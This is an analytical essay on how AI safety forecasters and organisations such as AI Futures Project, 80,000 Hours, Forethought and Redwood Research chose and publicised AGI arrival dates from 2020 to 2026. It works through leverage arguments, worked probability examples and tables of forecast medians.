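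Lifland then added that he thought he had given some weight to this point in 2025, though he wasn't sure it had made a difference. He said that how well the story would spread had not been an explicit consideration. This is the closest any author came to giving a leverage or urgency argument for the choice of year. But Lifland was recalling the decision about a year later, after someone had suggested the reason to him, so his account is weak evidence about what happened.

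### The title and the headlines

The title made the year even more prominent. Kokotajlo had argued for a while for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but when the team surveyed its members on names, he ranked it third, behind *What 2027 Looks Like* and *Crunchtime 2027*. Colleagues had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He also had a sentimental reason, since he saw the project as the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he had published in 2021 that had held up well. In hindsight, he thought that of his three choices, only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better than *AI 2027*. A participant pointed out that even this option had come with a web address containing the year.

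Yudkowsky thought the authors had given up "credibility come 2027" for short-term gains with their title, though he hadn't told them so before publication. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had. A defender of the title doubted that any of the alternatives would have attracted as much attention.

Some journalists took 2027 as the forecast. In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied the authors had been confident of that year. Several articles also compared the authors' old most likely year with the central estimate from a new model, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. Lifland called the comparison wrong but understandable, because the authors hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently.

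### Which forecasts people hear

In mid-2025, a writer who had joined the LessWrong community in 2011 proposed that its members seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world still felt much the same in 2028.

Oliver Habryka, whom Kokotajlo and colleagues credit as one of the three people who built the AI 2027 website, replied that 2028 was far too early. He said most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought the most likely period was something like 2032 to 2037. The writer hadn't known this, and said almost everything they heard was about AGI in the next few years. Another participant said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that also predicted AGI by about 2027, had reached far more ordinary readers than other forecasts. That participant said an outsider would naturally assume that AI safety people considered 2027 to 2029 a reasonable median.

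Habryka agreed that coverage was biased toward very short timelines but thought this made sense. He wrote that the worlds where things happen very soon are the ones that "from the perspective of a reasonable humanity require action now". He explained in a footnote that this assumes governments will weigh risks sensibly in the future, so scenarios with later arrivals can wait.

This is the urgency argument, and Habryka doubted its premise. He was pessimistic about humanity doing reasonable things and thought the outcome would be very hard to change if AI came within five years. He suggested that people might just want to grieve over such scenarios, but he saw "lots of hope" if AI took 5 to 15 years. So he seems to have thought that leverage was highest in scenarios later than those getting the most coverage. When challenged, he said he wasn't even sure that the emphasis on early dates was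 strategic. He wanted more scenarios with longer timelines and offered to collaborate on them, but he wasn't comfortable telling others not to raise the alarm about something that might happen very soon.

This is the clearest known case of such arguments shaping which forecasts people hear. Someone who helped publish the best-known early scenario agreed that the public was hearing earlier dates than his acquaintances expected, and he defended the gap by citing when people need to act. But he made this defense after the coverage appeared, so it doesn't show that this reasoning produced the coverage.

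Another participant thought it probably hadn't, because short forecasts spread more easily than long ones whether or not anyone has a strategic reason to promote them. They suggested correcting for that advantage fully before deciding how much extra attention early scenarios deserve. The advantage could easily be large. Suppose that two of ten forecasters have a median of 2028 and the other eight have 2034, and that each early forecast reaches ten times as many people as each late one. About 71% of the forecasts people encounter will then have a median of 2028, though only 20% of the forecasters hold that view.

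Nothing in the exchange shows that the coverage changed anyone's credence. Habryka's acquaintances apparently still expected AI years later than the dates in the news. Kokotajlo joined the discussion to confirm that he had sincerely thought timelines were as short as the story suggested. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before, and that autumn he moved his median to around 2030. If publicizing an early date made his own forecast earlier, other influences outweighed that effect.

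The coverage seems to have misled the original post's writer about what other people believed. That could eventually affect credences, because anyone who defers to the community will move toward the view they think it holds. One reader had guessed that *AI 2027* might give its scenario only a 10% chance, and might have been published because most people gave it far less. The writer answered that most people can't treat a severe outcome as 10% likely, and will decide either that it won't happen or that it's the default. On this view, people warned of a 10% chance can end up with a much higher credence than the person who warned them. The writer offered no evidence of how readers had responded. Lifland has said that one advantage of a scenario over an abstract argument is that it feels "more pressing or real".

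### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

On March 20, 2025, a few weeks before *AI 2027* came out, 80,000 Hours responded to early AGI dates by announcing that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. Many people in effective altruism consult the organization about their careers. It would keep its existing advice on other problems online, but readers shouldn't expect new articles on topics with no bearing on AGI for the foreseeable future.

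The organization called AGI by 2030 "plausible" but "far from guaranteed", and gave no probability. It also noted that people had done fairly little work to reduce the risks. That makes AI neglected relative to other problems but doesn't distinguish early arrival from late, so it would be a reason to work on AI even if AGI were thirty years away. The most time-sensitive reason was that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. This urgency argument requires that window to close soon, which could happen well before AGI arrives.

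A reader who gave AGI by 2030 only a 20% chance could have accepted the whole case. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so the change was mainly in how much it concentrated on that problem. By the staff's account, their beliefs about timelines changed before their plans did. They wrote that 2030 was much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that people in effective altruism had pushed them to check whether their plans matched their beliefs.

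80,000 Hours kept its plan to focus more on AGI after its forecast moved later. The current version of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), refers to AGI "within the next decade". A footnote explains that the wording was "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, and that the organization now considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above half.

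One critic would have preferred a separate AGI project that left the old organization intact. The critic argued that if AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines. A staff member agreed that such work was important, but replied that the website didn't reflect the urgency they felt. Another said the website didn't convey the possibility of short timelines well, and wanted to make that possibility very prominent. As with *AI 2027*, a judgment about what mattered would therefore affect which dates readers saw, and people who go to an organization for advice have some reason to defer to it.

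### A "mainstream view" made of plausible dates

Later in 2025, a cognitive scientist who had criticized effective altruism's views on AI for years wrote that the movement's mainstream view now appeared to be that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, citing 80,000 Hours, discussion on the EA Forum and *AI 2027* as examples. But 80,000 Hours had called its date plausible, and *AI 2027* used a date that its authors had described as earlier than their median forecasts.

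Most of the critic's detailed objections were to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by two other writers in the movement. One of them replied that the essay hadn't argued for AGI by 2030. This writer thought AGI was unlikely by then if it meant AI that outperformed every human at essentially every cognitive skill. Over the previous six months to a year, the writer had also come to see short timelines as less likely.

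The post is poor evidence that most people in the movement expected AGI by 2030, because the critic had no poll of their views. It is better evidence of how the emphasis on early dates came across. Even a close and unsympathetic reader could conclude that the movement expected AGI by 2030, when several of the people the movement was listening to had said only that it might happen.

### Whether a year's difference matters

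Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, thought people were paying far too much attention to timelines. In a post on the EA Forum, she argued that plans that change with every new forecast are probably too fragile, and that most updates make no difference to what someone with a robust project should do. She thought a pause, for example, was worth demanding whether AI arrived a little earlier or later than expected.

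She suspected people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to be right. She had also seen people abandon good projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They seemed to think work counted only if they finished it before the median date. Someone with a median of 2029 should still count about half the value of a project that matures that year, plus anything it achieves before then.

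A commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year but thought better forecasts would still be very useful. The commenter said that most people with important decisions to make, including people in government, don't yet believe powerful AI could come within a decade, and that careful forecasting had already drawn some of them to the issue. Elmore replied that forecasts were a poor way to persuade such people because they create panic and lead to quibbling over the numbers.

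Her objection is convincing for small revisions but less so for large ones. Kokotajlo thought moving *AI 2027* to 2028 would have changed none of its implications, and 80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it moved its dates later. But the choice between a ten-year training path and a job available now can easily depend on whether AI is five years away or thirty, and 80,000 Hours cited a change of roughly that kind, over five years, as a reason for its new strategy.

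## 2026: the leverage claim is disputed and given numbers

For ten years, people weighing the leverage argument had mostly asked how much their work would reduce the risk from AI if AI came early or late. In Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill also considered how good the future would be if that work succeeded. Cotton-Barratt, whose 2015 report first put the argument into a formula, commented on drafts of the note.

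Taylor and MacAskill compared three scenarios, in which AI can do all the work of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each scenario was.

In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company very likely builds the AI, in a world much like that of early 2026. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement covers it. AI then improves very fast, mostly through better software. The AI safety field is fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but it has too little time to spend most of the money well.

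By 2035, the United States probably still leads, but today's leading companies may have lost their position to other companies or to a government project, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. Society has had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States. The safety field has had almost twenty more years to learn and save money, though it may find little worth funding if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China. Taylor and MacAskill also expected AI to improve more slowly after a late arrival, because if each advance is hard to make, AI takes longer both to arrive and to go from human level to far beyond it.

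### Two ways to improve the future

In this framework, people can make AI takeover less likely, or they can improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the total gain as

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

Here P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and K is the value of a future without takeover, on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript b marks the values if people do nothing special, and x marks the values if they use their resources as well as they can. The first term, called takeover impact, is the gain from preventing takeover. The second, called trajectory impact, is the gain from improving a future without takeover.

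The first term includes Kb, so preventing takeover is worth more when a future without takeover looks better. If that future would be worth 0.5, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.005. If it would probably end in dictatorship and is worth only 0.1, the same cut gains 0.001. Earlier versions of the leverage argument compared only how much the risk could be cut.

### Putting a value on a future without takeover

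To estimate K for each date, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from the chance that it turns out close to the best possible. They listed four conditions such a future would have to meet, and each author estimated the chances separately. Each chance in the table assumes that no AI takeover occurs and that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
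|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values have influence | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (K) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are "good enough" if the people who hold them would, after careful reflection, work out what a near-best future requires. The last condition fails if people fix their values too early, if AI-made propaganda corrupts them, or if groups with different values can't strike good bargains.

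In the first row, 2035 comes out best because of how Taylor estimated two dangers. The first is a coup in a United States that dominates the world. Taylor put the chance of American dominance at 85% for 2027, 55% for 2035 and 35% for 2045, and the chance of a coup in that case at 22%, 10% and 7%, which gives a risk of about 19%, 6% and 2%. The second is Chinese dominance, to which Taylor gave a 10%, 30% and 50% chance. Taylor thought it would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time, for a risk of 5%, 15% and 25%. The total is roughly 24%, 21% and 27%, close to the figures in the table. Waiting until 2035 reduces the American risk by more than it increases the Chinese risk, but with a wait until 2045 the Chinese increase is larger.

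The last row gives the result that matters for leverage. For Taylor, a future without takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much (0.27/0.21) if AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027. For MacAskill, the ratio is about 1.5 (0.068/0.044). A person would therefore have to cut the risk of takeover by about 1.3 or 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

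The two estimates of K differ by a factor of about four or five for 2027. This difference cancels out when either is used to compare two dates, but it affects the choice between preventing takeover and improving what comes afterwards. If the future is worth only 0.044 by default, there is far more room to improve it.

The note gives 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045, but the product is about 0.157. With this correction, work aimed at 2045 must cut risk about 75% more than work aimed at 2035 on Taylor's figures, not 93% more. The middle date, 2035, still comes out ahead.

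### How much rests on the least certain guesses

Taylor and MacAskill named extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of an early arrival, but that row of their table explains little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. It makes the later date 5% better by Taylor's estimates and 8% better by MacAskill's. The rows for values and for reflection contribute 14% and 10% in Taylor's estimates, and 22% and 21% in MacAskill's. Concentration of power also affects the values row, since a world run by 100 people would count there, but how much is a guess.

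Taylor called the numbers in both of those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection. The two rows also matter much less to anyone who thinks a decent future is worth nearly as much as a near-best one. If the only requirements are avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, Taylor's values are 0.74 for 2027 and 0.77 for 2035, and MacAskill's are 0.79 and 0.84. Work aimed at 2027 would then have to cut takeover risk only 4% or 6% more. So most of the 29% and 54% depends on a view about ethics rather than a forecast about AI.

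Even the larger figures are much smaller than the median estimate in the 2015 model, which gave early scenarios a tenfold advantage from neglectedness alone. A penalty of 1.54 would hardly matter if early scenarios were still that neglected, but it could outweigh the advantage if that had shrunk to, say, 1.4.

Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on the numbers. They initially thought that longer timelines would probably mean a better future, because a very early arrival seemed so chaotic, and they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance would become. After the exercise, they thought a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have put the short scenario first. They considered the formula more important than the estimates, since it shows that the value of preventing takeover depends on what would follow.

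### Separate advice for researchers and funders

To choose a date, people also have to know how much they could reduce the risk in each scenario. Forethought noted that effective altruism had grown by roughly 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. But governments and other funders would also have eight more years to notice the problem, and the risk would probably be lower to begin with.

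With the logarithmic returns of the 2015 model, a small group's effect on the outcome depends on its share of all the relevant work, so its effect shrinks if it grows more slowly than the total. Suppose its resources grow by 15% a year while the total grows by 30%. After eight years the group has three times as much to spend, but its effect on the outcome is less than half what it would have been at the start.

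Taylor and MacAskill found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once would pass the 30–50% test, and advised them to focus on short timelines. They thought funders should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, skilled people will probably be in short supply and new organizations will have no time to grow, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers under human control, and this could absorb far more money than hiring people.

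This advice doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 needs to cut risk 3.9 times as much in the early scenario (3 × 1.29) on Taylor's figures, or 4.6 times as much on MacAskill's. A researcher might reasonably expect to meet the original threshold but not this higher one.

For people trying to improve futures in which AI does not take over, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommended focusing on even later arrival dates, such as 2045. Such improvements are wasted if AI takes over, and they thought takeover was less likely if AI arrived late, because slower progress would give people more time to react and to use weaker, trusted AI to monitor stronger AI. They took seriously one counterargument, that the AI of the mid-2020s might be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, and that AI arriving late is more likely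 to have a different design.

They couldn't tell whether people could improve the future more after an early arrival or a late one. People would understand the problems better in 2045, but the safety community would probably have lost its close ties to the leading AI projects. That uncertainty could easily reverse the recommendation. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% for 2027 and 90% for 2045, an improvement would be worth one and a half times as much with the later date. Losing just over a third of one's ability to make the improvement would outweigh this.

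### Ord's worry that a hedge has become a bet

A reader of the note's forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, suspected that the community gave later dates too little priority because of "social/systemic biases". Ord had already proposed that effective altruists weren't giving enough weight to longer timelines when Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, asked EA Forum users to suggest a subject for a week of debate. He accepted that people should hedge against AI arriving early, when the world is least prepared, but called what they were doing "more of a full-on bet".

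One participant thought most effective altruists had reasonable median forecasts and feared that the topic would lead to another argument about dates. Ord replied that the median could be right and the plans still wrong, because half the probability lies beyond the median and he saw too little work aimed at that half. He was therefore criticizing decision weights, which people could change without changing their credences.

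That March, Ord made the full case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival was 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He argued that anyone should hold a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much and no one has a strong reason to think that they alone see clearly.

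Ord also suspected that much of the public disagreement came from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who worry about AI talk about the next few years because arrival that soon would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative people point out that arrival in 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord said both claims were true of his own distribution. If he is right, some people who seem to hold short timelines are saying which scenario should take priority, while their listeners expect a forecast. He offered this as an impression and didn't estimate how common it was.

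He had softened his accusation by then. He wrote that people in AI safety were already hedging strongly and that there was "even a risk" they were betting on an early arrival. He wasn't sure, because nobody could easily see the whole range of their work. He based his concern on hearing many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

That is weak evidence of a bet. As the example of 500 people with two possible dates showed, a group that wants to match its total effort to its credences may have to put everyone on the early scenario first. To show that the community was betting, someone would have to measure where its work is going and estimate how much it will do later. Another forum user even thought people were hedging too little against early arrival. They had seen almost no research on how to solve problems outside alignment if AI came soon, and wanted more work on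 delaying AI.

### Plans that take five years or more

Ord gave two reasons to prepare for AI arriving late. The first was that the world of 2035 could be very different. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. In the next nine years, the leading companies might go bankrupt, China might catch up in making chips or invade Taiwan, and mass unemployment might transform the politics of AI. He concluded that people should be less eager to fit their plans to today's conditions, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments. He also thought they should avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late, a danger Cotton-Barratt had raised in 2015.

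The second reason was that some of the most valuable projects take years to produce results. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about existential risk, because he thought AI might arrive too soon for it to matter. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

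He used another book as an example. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book would therefore have 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later.

This calculation uses credence alone. Suppose that work does three times as much good if AI comes within those five years. A project that took effect immediately would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while one that missed the early scenario would be worth 0.8. Waiting would lose 43% of the value instead of 20%. The book would still be the better choice if, apart from the delay, it did more than 1.75 times as much good as the quick alternative.

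Ord accepted the main point of this correction. He wrote that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He still guessed that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

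### Why Greenblatt still favored short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, weighted by quality, should still focus on short timelines. He expected more leverage there partly because early scenarios are more neglected and people can target their work better, since less will have changed by then. Early scenarios are also riskier, and he thought most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher, though he noted that this depended on his views about the level of risk and which work is best.

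His last reason for higher leverage was psychological. People who aim at an early date can work in "near mode", the practical, concrete way people think about things close to them, rather than the more abstract way they think about distant ones. He expected this to have several benefits, mostly from avoiding cognitive biases, but he didn't list them or cite evidence. He might have meant, for example, that a researcher who asks what a particular company should do with next year's model will probably notice practical obstacles that someone planning for 2045 would miss.

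Cotton-Barratt had treated the same attraction to close and concrete problems as a bias that might draw people toward early scenarios. Planners who work this way could also come to feel that an early arrival is more likely, because they have pictured it in so much detail. Greenblatt didn't discuss that possibility, and his comment isn't evidence that it happens. But this reason for leverage involves how people think about a scenario more directly than the other reasons do, so it is the most likely to affect their credence by accident.

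Greenblatt's case rested on his probabilities as well as on leverage. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. He said these figures lean toward his own view before he defers to others. The difference from Ord's 20% within five years matters, even though their milestones aren't the same. If leverage is three times as high in the first five years, that period would get 43% of the effort under Ord's credence and 75% under Greenblatt's. To get half of the effort, it would need four times the leverage under Ord's credence but no advantage under Greenblatt's.

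So two people can agree about leverage and still disagree about where most of the effort should go. Greenblatt's conclusion depends more on the leverage argument if "short" means the first two and a half years. At a credence of 25%, early scenarios should get more than half of the effort only if their leverage is more than three times that of later ones.

He also expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and do little harm there, and he thought work aimed at long timelines transferred less well in practice. A commenter doubted that short-timelines work did little harm, writing that Anthropic and others seemed to justify building powerful AI on the ground that it might come soon anyway, and so pushed the technology forward. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, a company that races for this reason makes things worse by making it arrive sooner. Someone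 else replied that Greenblatt wasn't addressing people at AI companies, since they have no real power to slow their employers down. The commenter answered that people choose to work for these companies and to fund them.

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of work should go to improving futures in which there is no takeover, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. Taylor and MacAskill had recommended something close to this. Greenblatt didn't agree with either claim, but said he was very uncertain.

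### Where doom and survival lie

The higher risk in early scenarios can be a reason to focus on either early or late ones, depending on how high the risk is overall. Oscar Delaney distinguished the two cases in *What timelines to act on*. If a person thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, most of the danger may lie in unusually early scenarios, and Delaney called working on those "firefighting". If they think catastrophe is very likely, most of their hope may lie in unusually late scenarios, so it may be better to prepare for those. Delaney called this "playing to your outs", a card-game term for playing as if the card that can save you will turn up.

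Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. An optimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% in that case and 5% otherwise. Early arrival then contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 4, so 60% of the total risk comes from early arrival. A pessimist might put the risk at 99% for early arrival and 85% for late arrival. The chance that AI arrives early and catastrophe is avoided is then 0.2%, compared with 12% for late arrival, so 98% of the total chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from late arrival.

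These shares don't show how far work can change the outcome, but the S-shaped curve from the 2022 spending model allows a rough estimate. If equal effort moves people equally far along that curve, it changes the risk about four times as much in the optimist's early scenario as in the late one, and about thirteen times as much in the pessimist's late scenario as in the early one. People who agree on the dates and the shape of the curve can therefore disagree about which scenario offers more leverage.

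Delaney found the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggested focusing on the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance AI will have arrived. On Greenblatt's figures, that would be around early 2029, two years before his median. This conveniently turns a leverage judgment into a date, but listeners could easily mistake that date for a central forecast.

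### Levin's calculation

In June 2026, Trevor Levin published a calculation that produces a full distribution adjusted for leverage. In *Timelines to what?*, he argued that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI will reach a given level of ability. Some of those decisions come before AI can automate its own development, but many come later, including how to use AI's abilities if people avoid the worst risks.

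Levin mostly deferred to Greenblatt on AI's progress. In a recent conversation, Greenblatt had endorsed a rough split of how much decisions in each period matter: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This split is separate from the odds that AI arrives in each period. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a one in four chance by September 2028, well above the 15% of importance he placed before 2029.

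Levin then multiplied the shares by his estimates of leverage, which were 3 for the first period, 1 for each of the next two and 1/3 for the last. This gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% when rescaled to total 100%. Levin called the result the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

The multipliers have a weak source. Levin adapted them from the median answers to "a slightly different question" in a 2024 internal survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He said the numbers might be totally wrong, but he thought the arguments for larger ones were about as good as those for smaller ones. The rows below show his result with other multipliers.

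| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin's) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

With an early multiplier of 2 and a late one of 1/2, the period before 2029 still gets the largest share, but only narrowly. With multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, it falls behind both 2029–2032 and the years after 2036. The late discount also matters a good deal. If Levin had tripled the early share and left the late one alone, the period before 2029 would have got 35%. The early multiplier would have to be about 3.9 to give that period more than half with the late discount in place.

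Levin's example was a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. He supposed that it would make a person 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and have no effect after that. On importance alone, taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points, slightly more than the 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points for skipping it. With Levin's multipliers, skipping it scores about 87 and taking it about 61.

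This decision needs far less leverage than the question of where most effort should go. Skipping the degree is the better choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, and the late multiplier makes no difference because the degree has no effect after 2036. But if the degree doubled a person's effectiveness, the early multiplier would have to be above 3. Levin, who was on leave from a master's program and didn't expect to return, was careful not to say that nobody should take a degree. He noted that it is a fairly flexible investment, since it is still useful if the early scenario doesn't happen. He considered research aimed at a late arrival a worse investment, because it is less neglected and researchers have to guess what the technology will look like.

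*Timelines to what?* also bears on Ord's worry. Levin wasn't sure that the AI safety field's actual division of effort was far from 44/24/19/13. By Ord's standards, that split would tilt heavily toward the near term, since his median of 2038 puts more than half of the probability in the period that gets 13% of the effort. Levin had no more data on the field's work than Ord did. The two could disagree about whether the same split was a sensible hedge or a bet.

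### If someone took 44% for a credence

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 26% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That forecast is the right comparison for the "44% before 2029" figure, which readers could easily mistake for the chance that AI arrives by then.

The reader would be wrong by 18 percentage points. A probability of 26% is odds of about 0.35 to 1, and 44% is about 0.79 to 1, so the mistake would more than double the reader's estimate of the odds of early automation.

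A reader who treated the whole DIAL distribution as a forecast would put the median around the start of 2030, only about a year before Greenblatt's median of March 2031. So someone who checked only the median might not notice that the chance of arrival before 2029 was badly wrong.

If the reader then applied Levin's multipliers to the mistaken forecast, the share for the years before 2029 would rise from 44% to 73%. The share for the years after 2036 would be about 2%, down from the 40% Greenblatt gave them. A career adviser using those figures would tell almost everyone to drop any plan that takes more than a few years.

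Levin labeled each step clearly, so people who read the post are less likely to make this mistake. A recent graduate who commented on it found the "specific numbers" for leverage very clarifying, so at least that reader understood what had changed the figures. People who hear only the 44% secondhand would have less information about how it was reached.

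## How stated forecasts changed from 2020 to 2026, by group

Forecasts can be hard to compare because some are for AI that can do any job, others are for AI that can pass four particular tests, and forecasters sometimes change the milestone between forecasts. Broadly, forecasters in the AI safety community moved their dates earlier until the end of 2024, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Machine-learning researchers barely changed theirs until 2023. The best data on the timelines of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run predictions, covers only a few months around the end of 2022.

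### Forecasters in the AI safety community

Cotra's 2020 forecast was the standard reference point at the time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew the amount, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also describes Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which assumed AI would speed up its own development. That change moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

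Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest public record of forecasts. The AI Futures Project collected their medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies a shift of about a year and a half, taken from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
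|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

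The first two dates for Kokotajlo are rough medians that the project derived from the chance he gave, first 30% and later 40%, that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. His November 2020 date is for the point of no return instead of AGI, so the biggest jump in the table, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, compares answers to two different questions. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that his timelines had been getting shorter, but these figures can't show by how much.

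Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years earlier and Kokotajlo's moved one year earlier, narrowing the gap from 31 years to three. Over the next nine months both medians moved later, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. At the end of that period, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

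Kokotajlo's AGI forecast looks steadier when measured in years remaining than as a calendar date. His median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026.

Greenblatt forecasts a different milestone, the full automation of AI research. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, he lowered his probability that this would happen before 2028 (Greenblatt, 2025). He wrote on Redwood Research's blog that most scenarios that early now seemed to need a trend-breaking breakthrough. He saw a case for raising his probability for 2033, but thought other evidence outweighed it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. His spring 2026 forecast gives a 26% chance by the end of 2028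 and a median of March 2031, but it is for full automation of AI research, so it doesn't update the 6% estimate.

Small differences between stated forecasts may mean nothing. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more closely, they found they were close to Lifland on both coding and general ability, and said their views weren't "that stable on reflection".

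In March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038. He has no earlier forecast of his own to compare it with, but in 2014 he planned around an expert survey whose median for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The date he works with is therefore only two years earlier than it was in 2014, but it is now 12 years away instead of 26.

### Repeat forecasts by the same people

In April 2026, one forecaster charted the AGI forecasts of people who had published at least two dated forecasts and had given some indication of their uncertainty. The forecaster accepted any definition of AGI close to AI that could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

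In 2023 and 2024, most people on the chart moved their forecasts earlier, but Besiroglu, one of the skeptics who offered the 2022 bet, did not. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, moved their forecasts later. Only Todd moved earlier that year. Amodei had said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier, including the person who made the chart.

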